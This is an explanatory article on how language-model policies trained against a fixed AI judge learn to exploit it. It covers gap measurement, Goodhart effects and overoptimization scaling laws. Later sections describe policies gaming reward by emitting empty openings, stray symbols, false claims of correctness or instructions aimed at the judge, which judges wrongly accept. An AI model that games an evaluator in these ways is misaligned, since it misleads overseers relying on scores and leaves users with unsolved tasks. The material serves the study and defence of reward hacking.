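# Overfitting to a fixed judge, and how train-test gaps are measured in language-model fine-tuning

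## Judges, correct answers and two different gaps

Overfitting to a fixed judge happens when a language model learns to get higher scores from one judge without getting better at the task. The judge is usually a second language model that scores the first model's answers. Training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. Because the judge never changes, its systematic mistakes persist throughout training, and an answer that exploits one scores as well as a correct answer.

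The same training run can also produce a more familiar problem, where the model does well on the questions it was trained on and worse on new ones. Both problems make a training score look too good, but they have different causes, and a single pair of numbers often reflects both.

### Imitation and reinforcement

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) sorts this later training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning toward human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result.

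Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers written by a person or a stronger model. The training algorithm raises the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those examples. This works well for teaching a format or a procedure, but Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that a perfect imitator only matches its demonstrator.

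Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with graded attempts. The model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy can find by chance a method or a trick that no demonstrator showed, and the update will reinforce either one if it scores well. This does not necessarily produce much new ability. In Verma's own small-scale runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

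### One step of GRPO

A score of 0.7 may be good on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the policy's score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead compares each answer's score with those of the policy's other answers to the same prompt. One step of GRPO works as follows.

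1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; smaller experiments often use 8.
2. Score every answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Change the policy's weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

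A clipping rule limits the gain from changing token probabilities in any one update. The original algorithm also penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference model's, but some later experiments omit this penalty.

If two of eight answers score 1 and six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. For this reason, Verma's first run stayed at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps. The GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

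This procedure depends on correctness only through the scores. Suppose all eight answers are wrong but a judge accepts two of them. A program comparing them with the correct answer would have scored all eight zero, so they would not have changed the model. With the judge's scores, the two accepted answers get +1.73 each, just as two correct ones would.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score the policy's outputs. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from the policy's solution and compares it with a reference answer. The policy earns a fixed reward if the two match and zero otherwise. The *Tulu 3* training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints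 that a program could check.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes its scores from a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first version. In the form they call canonical, a language model compares pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Their direct variant drops the reward model. For each answer, an off-the-shelf language model assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The reward is the average score, weighted by those probabilities and then rescaled.

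Experiments with a fixed judge mostly use the direct form. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave the judge a problem and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang based the reward on the balance between the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) queried their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward.

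Developers use judges that make mistakes because many tasks have no reliable checker. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the same work, give the example of a coding agent that should write code that is maintainable and passes the tests. No program reliably scores maintainability, writing quality or open-ended research, and human graders can't keep up when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a judge assess each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

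A judge's errors are hardest to measure on the tasks that most need a judge. Researchers usually study judges on mathematics instead, where reference answers exist, and withhold those answers from both the judge and the training algorithm. Kenton and colleagues do this, and they warn that persuasive but wrong answers may be substantially harder for a judge to spot in subjective domains. Results from mathematics may therefore understate the problem elsewhere.

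An answer checker can make mistakes. Wang examined 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, drawn from runs where the policy's answer format had drifted, and found that 5.7% were marked wrong because of errors in extracting the answer. A policy can also reach the right number through bad reasoning. Still, a checker marks final answers accurately enough that most studies use it as ground truth, meaning the best available standard of correctness.

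### Two gaps and their sum

The **train-validation gap** is a policy's average score on its training prompts minus its average score on held-out prompts. The same scorer grades both sets.

The **judge-truth gap** is the judge's average score minus the policy's true accuracy. Both are measured on the same prompts, with only the scorer changing. The term comes from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the broader mismatch between what the developers want and the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises.

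A developer training against a judge sees the judge's score on training prompts. What the developer wants to know is true accuracy on new prompts. The difference between those two numbers contains both gaps:

judge score on training prompts − true accuracy on held-out prompts
= (judge score on training prompts − judge score on held-out prompts)
+ (judge score on held-out prompts − true accuracy on held-out prompts)

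The equation is exact because the right-hand side subtracts the judge's held-out score and then adds it back. The numbers below are invented to show how differently the same total can be divided.

| Invented example | Policy trained on a judge | Policy trained by RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Score on training prompts | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score on held-out prompts | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| True accuracy on held-out prompts | 0.70 | 0.77 |
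| Train-validation gap | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Judge-truth gap on held-out prompts | 0.17 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The totals are nearly equal, at 0.20 for the judge-trained policy and 0.18 for the RLVR policy. Most of the judge-trained policy's total comes from the judge being wrong, with a judge-truth gap of 0.17 and a train-validation gap of 0.03. The RLVR policy's total is all train-validation gap, since the example treats the checker as the truth and so its judge-truth gap is zero.

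The judge-trained policy has a train-validation gap six times smaller, but it does worse on new problems, at 0.70 against 0.77. A small train-validation gap shows that the score is similar on both sets of prompts, but not whether a high score means good answers. The same caution applies to Kenton and colleagues' finding that the gap is smaller under a judge than under an answer checker.

### False positives and the acceptance rate

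For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In one of Wang's false positives, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge several times the policy's size gave the answer a score of 0.82.

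Acceptance, the share of all answers that the judge passes, follows from these rates and the policy's accuracy:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

This is the law of total probability. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that a judge's acceptance rate can misstate a policy's accuracy even when the policy hasn't exploited the judge. The paper's example judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It would accept 60% of answers from a policy that is right half the time, and 84% from one that is right 90% of the time. The acceptance rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75% and understates it when accuracy is above 75%. Anyone who knows how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones (the false-positive rate) can recover the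 accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate from the overall acceptance rate, then dividing by the difference between the judge's two rates.

Training against the judge makes that correction unreliable because it changes which wrong answers the policy produces. The false-positive rate depends on both the judge and the answers being judged, so it can rise while the judge's weights stay frozen if the policy starts making errors that the judge is less likely to catch. In another example with invented numbers, the true-positive rate stays at 0.90, accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Acceptance then rises from 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 to 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. A developer who corrected the new figure with the old rates would estimate accuracy at about 0.92 instead of 0.50.

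Wang measured a real case of this, in which a policy with half a billion parameters trained for 150 steps against a judge with three billion. On 200 held-out grade-school problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. By the end, correct answers could account for at most 0.25 of the 0.91 accepted, so at least 0.66 of all answers were wrong but accepted. Since 0.75 of all answers were wrong, the judge accepted at least 88% of the wrong answers.

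Zhou found a larger divergence in self-play, where one model both writes the answers and judges them. Acceptance rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The starting figures fit the formula: 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, which affects how far the result generalises. Acceptance can't exceed 1, so the judge-truth gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With step-by-step reasoning restored, a model of the same size started at an accuracy of 0.836, and its gap after self-play was 0.086.

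The formula also ties the two gaps together. If a judge's two rates are the same on training and held-out prompts, then

train-validation gap in judge score = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × train-validation gap in accuracy

A lenient judge therefore shrinks the measured gap. Suppose the judge in the table accepts 96% of correct answers and 66% of wrong ones. Scores of 0.90 and 0.87 then correspond to true accuracies of 0.80 on training prompts and 0.70 on held-out prompts, so a ten-point gap in accuracy appears as a three-point gap in the judge's scores. Comparing a judge's train-validation gap directly with an answer checker's is risky unless someone has also measured accuracy on both sets of prompts.

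### Two meanings of "overfitting"

Researchers use "overfitting" for both gaps. A policy overfits to the prompts when it memorises its training problems, and to the judge when it learns what that particular judge accepts. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert reserves "overfitting" for cases where the same measure of success gives different results on different splits of the data. Lambert uses "over-optimization" for cases where the proxy score improves, even on the validation set, while performance on the real goal gets worse.

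The standard test for overfitting scores the policy on prompts it has never seen, which detects only memorisation of the training problems. A judge that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer on training prompts will usually accept it on new ones too, so if the policy keeps giving such answers, its training and held-out scores rise together. Wang's acceptance figures all come from held-out problems, and they looked like progress. Detecting the judge-truth gap requires scoring the answers to held-out prompts with reference answers, human labels or, for tasks with neither, a gold judge, which is a stronger evaluator that plays no part in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a stronger judge of this sort for tasks that no program can check, though it would only approximate the truth and would make errors of its own.

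## Why pushing up a judge's score eventually stops improving answers

A judge that is right about most answers can still be a poor target for training. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Raising the score further increases both quality and overrating at first, but past some point the extra score may come entirely from overrating.

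This is a case of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the usual wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

### How selection favours error

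The simplest way to push up a judge's score needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Each answer's score has two parts:

judge score = true quality + error

The winner will tend to have high quality, a large positive error, or both.

In an invented example, a policy gives three kinds of answers: 30% are correct and score 1, 68% are ordinary wrong answers and score 0, and 2% are wrong answers that the judge overrates and score 1.5. True quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an overrated answer's entire score is error. The highest-scoring of n independently sampled answers is correct when the n answers include a correct one and no overrated one, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ.

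| Answers per prompt | Chance that the winner is correct | Winner's average score | Share of that score due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 22% |
| 16 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 80% |

The judge's score rises all the way down the table, while accuracy peaks at eight answers and then falls. Choosing from a few answers helps because correct answers are common and overrated ones are rare. This judge misjudges only one answer in fifty, but it gives those answers its highest scores. With 64 answers, nearly three quarters of the groups contain an overrated answer, and in those groups an overrated answer is always selected. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also traces over-optimisation of reward models mainly to errors among high-scoring answers, which do little harm under light optimisation but cause a collapse under heavy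 optimisation.

Error's share of the winning score can stay constant as selection gets harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The winning score then splits between them in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the best of 10 answers scores about 2.2 above average (in standard deviations of quality) and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. Half of each score is error, so the judge's overestimate and the real gain in quality both roughly double.

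The share does grow when quality has a ceiling and error has none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that error is independent of quality and exponentially distributed. If the error averages 0.1, the expected quality of the selected answers reaches about 0.90 when only the top tenth are kept. Stricter selection doesn't raise expected quality any further, so all further gain in score is error. In the table, quality falls because only wrong answers have the largest errors.

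### Errors that recur across prompts

Best-of-n sampling consults the judge on every new prompt, so it can pick up any error the judge makes there. A trained policy answers new prompts by itself and can bring to them only what it learned in training. For training, it therefore helps to split the error again:

error = recurring part + prompt-specific part

The recurring part depends on features that answers to almost any prompt can have, such as length or a confident tone. The prompt-specific part is limited to one answer to one question, as when a judge wrongly accepts 418 as the product of 17 and 24.

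Each update changes weights that the policy uses for all prompts. Suppose every training prompt pushes the policy 0.1 units toward longer answers because of the recurring error, and one unit in a random direction because of the prompt-specific error. After 10 prompts, the pushes toward length add up to 1 and the random ones typically to about 3. After 10,000 prompts, the pushes toward length add up to 1,000 and the random ones typically to about 100. Real updates are messier, but the recurring pushes still accumulate while the random ones largely cancel.

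If a judge favours longer answers, a policy that learns to write them will score higher on new prompts too. But if the judge wrongly accepts 418 as the answer to one multiplication problem, learning that answer doesn't help the policy on the next problem. The policy can still exploit the error if it sees the same prompt often enough to memorise the answer, but this raises only its training score. Exploiting prompt-specific errors therefore widens the gap between training and validation scores, while exploiting recurring errors widens the gap between the judge's score and true quality on both training and held-out prompts. Many real errors fall between these two types, such as a mistake about percentages that recurs only in percentage problems.

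Length is the best-documented recurring error. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward score across 4,000 outputs. *PIKA* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.31 on 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model there chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still describe reward models as often overfitting to length and an overly agreeable tone.

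Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested learnable errors by adding faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Every training step used new questions, so the model couldn't benefit from memorising answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right number, accuracy stalled at a lower level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

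*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, draws the same distinction: a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Random errors multiply the useful part of the reward by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The survey cites an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which cuts this factor to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. The reversals followed no pattern across questions, so the policy learned no habit from them. This tolerance varies between models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

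### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can push up a learned judge's score before its answers get worse. Human ratings at the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's answers.

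They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. For each method they fitted a curve to the gold score, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

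Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. The coefficient α controls the early gain and β the later loss. The researchers chose these formulas after trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

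The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gold score there is α²/(4β) = 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The standard conversion for best-of-n sampling is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

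which puts the peak at n of about 147. By d = 4, or n of about 24 million, the whole gain has gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) instead, so the coefficients for one method can't stand in for the other's.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, later proved that the conversion formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which is usually true of long answers.

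The experiment's curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall as the number of sampled answers grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

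The team also varied the conditions one at a time.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant and let only β fall as the proxy grew.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data brought higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training, since four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 was substantially better.

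A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than a smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison involved only two sizes.

**Optimisation method.** Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The gold scores from the two methods looked much more similar when plotted against the proxy score. A KL figure from one method is therefore a poor guide to how the other will perform.

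Penalising KL divergence let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy, but the gold score at that distance was no better. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which they didn't test.

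Later work extended the results to direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality, so the policies exploited other errors besides length.

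Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the number of comparisons affects the peak gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but for the larger ones √(log M) fitted clearly better when the labels had no noise.

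Their theory also explains the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. If true quality is normally distributed, no policy within a KL divergence of K can improve it by more than √(2K) standard deviations, which is 2.8 at 4 nats. The data sets a second limit of a similar form, with roughly log M in place of K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, not the number of prompts used to train the policy. A larger KL budget therefore helps only while the judge has enough data to support it, and the budget should grow with log M. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

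### Theories of the decline

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, a common starting point. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score correlates imperfectly with the goal, because selecting high scores also selects noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the correlation no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, but not when they run to several pages.

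Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in the gold score to regressional Goodhart, but as calculated earlier, this effect can't make quality fall when the noise is independent and normal. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, which would fit with β shrinking as the reward model grows. This is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

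Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically, without random noise. They study small worlds with a finite number of states and actions, where every policy corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid. The proxy reward defines one direction through the solid and the true reward another. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which can lower the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline in this setting.

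In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's account, the effect of selecting answers by a judge's score depends on how often the judge makes extreme errors. They mostly assume that error is independent of quality. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top answers shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. Extreme errors are much more common if errors follow a power law. If the errors also have a thicker tail than true quality does, the correlation among the top answers becomes negative, and selecting more strictly does harm. As a rough guide for power-law errors, they suggest that a judge whose scores correlate at 0.99 with quality is safe only for picking the top 14%, or about the best of seven.

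### When a KL penalty fails

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. A reward model learns from answers close to those of the starting policy, so it should be most accurate near them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason for the penalty, and notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

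Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the frequency of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to its average score but only about 0.013 nats to its KL divergence from the starting policy. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in a million also adds at least 1 to the score, but less than 0.00003 nats to the divergence. A policy can therefore reach an enormous score while staying almost identical to its starting point, with no improvement in its answers. If the probability fell as e^(−t), each change would add about 1 nat.

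Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes average quality grow without bound. This can fail when error depends on quality. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on middling ones have a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero and have light tails, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from middling answers that the judge happens to overrate. Those answers are at most one standard deviation better than average, so even extreme selection can't raise average quality beyond that level.

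In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The counterexample is a reason not to read this as a general guarantee about average quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores on sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found nothing that a policy could easily exploit. They therefore suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from dependence between error and quality. They don't rule out that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

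A judge that scores answers between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, so the failure Kwa and colleagues describe doesn't apply to it. A KL penalty may still not protect against the judge's flaws, because the penalty depends on how rare a behaviour is under the starting policy, not on how bad it is. If 2% of the starting policy's answers contain a phrase that fools the judge, the KL divergence from that policy to one that always uses the phrase can be only ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

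*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small set of possible outputs, with an average true reward of 0.31 at the start, to show that the effect of selecting for a judge's score depends on which outputs the judge scores wrongly. When the judge overrates rare, poor outputs, selection first raises the average true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10. When the judge's largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start, so there is no early improvement for a KL penalty to preserve.

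*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes limiting a different measure, the chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio between the new and old probabilities, where KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it charges far more for making very rare answers common. The heavy-tailed policy that cost 0.013 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. If r is the correlation between judge score and true reward under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

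true gain ≥ (judge-score gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

If r = 0.9 and the judge-score gain and chi-squared divergence are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. For the same judge-score gain, the bound no longer guarantees improvement once the divergence passes about 5.3. To use the bound, a developer has to know r, which requires true scores for at least a sample of the starting policy's answers.

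## How training finds a particular flaw in a judge

Most of a judge's flaws never affect training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, so a flaw has an effect only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi therefore define a systematic false positive as exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

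### A run that collapsed into empty openings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across such a flaw when one of their training runs failed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and only had to check whether the two answers matched.

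During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave it 5,000 other questions from the same collection. For 94% of them, it wrote only a two-word phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. Nearly all its other answers were similar openings. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers, although the policy had stopped answering the questions, so the judge-truth gap on held-out prompts was about 0.9. The KL divergence surged despite a small KL penalty.

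Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty answers, even when given the correct one, because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on empty answers fell from 88% to zero. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. On the grade-school problems, it raised the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate from 88% to 96% and a 7-billion-parameter judge's from 13% to 88%.

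Many other judges shared the flaw. The researchers tried ten empty answers, including punctuation marks, a blank space and openings in several languages, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted these answers 81% of the time, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some cases were much worse than the averages. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the answer to 58% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

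Zhao and colleagues then trained a new judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them all. The new judge accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time, though none had appeared in its training data, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The same Qwen model accepted the empty answers 12.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.1% of the time after fine-tuning on the 160,000 graded answers alone. Adding the fragments helped more in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

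These tests used a fixed list of answers, and a policy in training can try others. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to check answers, and it became more accurate on a fixed test set. But a policy trained against it learned to exploit it, and the reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 iterations. The original model also accepted many nonsense answers in fixed tests, yet the policy trained against that model never exploited it.

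Chance also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which ten runs on mathematics problems used the same yes-or-no judge but different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They multiply two numbers that a developer can measure before training: how often the starting policy produces a pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplied by the number of answers per training step, the product gives the number of rewards that the pattern should earn per step at the start. They call this its exposure:

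exposure = answers per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that it produces 1% of the time and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.60, or about 1.5 rewards per step. Another that it produces 4% of the time and that the judge accepts 20% of the time earns about 2.0. Exposure therefore predicts that training will find the second pattern first, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the first. This assumes that a pattern takes over after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, so the one that earns them fastest takes over first.

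Adding up rewards across prompts makes sense only if one pattern works on many of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varies how many of its 64 prompts share an accepted wrong answer. The judge accepts exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so the false-positive rate stays fixed. Sharing a wrong answer across prompts can either suppress or amplify exploitation.

Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the judge. Thirteen of these kinds came from Huang and colleagues' tests and one from Zhao and colleagues'. On its own, the model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one.

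The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own answers, with some of the correct ones replaced by the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared once at each. A judge's false-positive rate on a pattern was the same for all three versions, so if a different pattern became dominant, the likely reason was the change in how often the policy initially produced it.

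Before training, the team measured both factors. They estimated the policy's rates from 4,000 sampled answers and each judge's rates from 471 problems. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 runs used four judges and covered hard and easy problems and all three versions of the model. Nine runs used three other judges on hard problems only, and three control runs used a model with no planted patterns. The team counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

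The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and it was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

False-positive rate alone was still a good guide to which patterns were at risk. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, Lyu and colleagues found that exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for false-positive rate. Exposure's advantage was largest in predicting which pattern would take off first. Exposure also predicted when a pattern would be exploited. The fitted curve puts exploitation at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in any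 main run.

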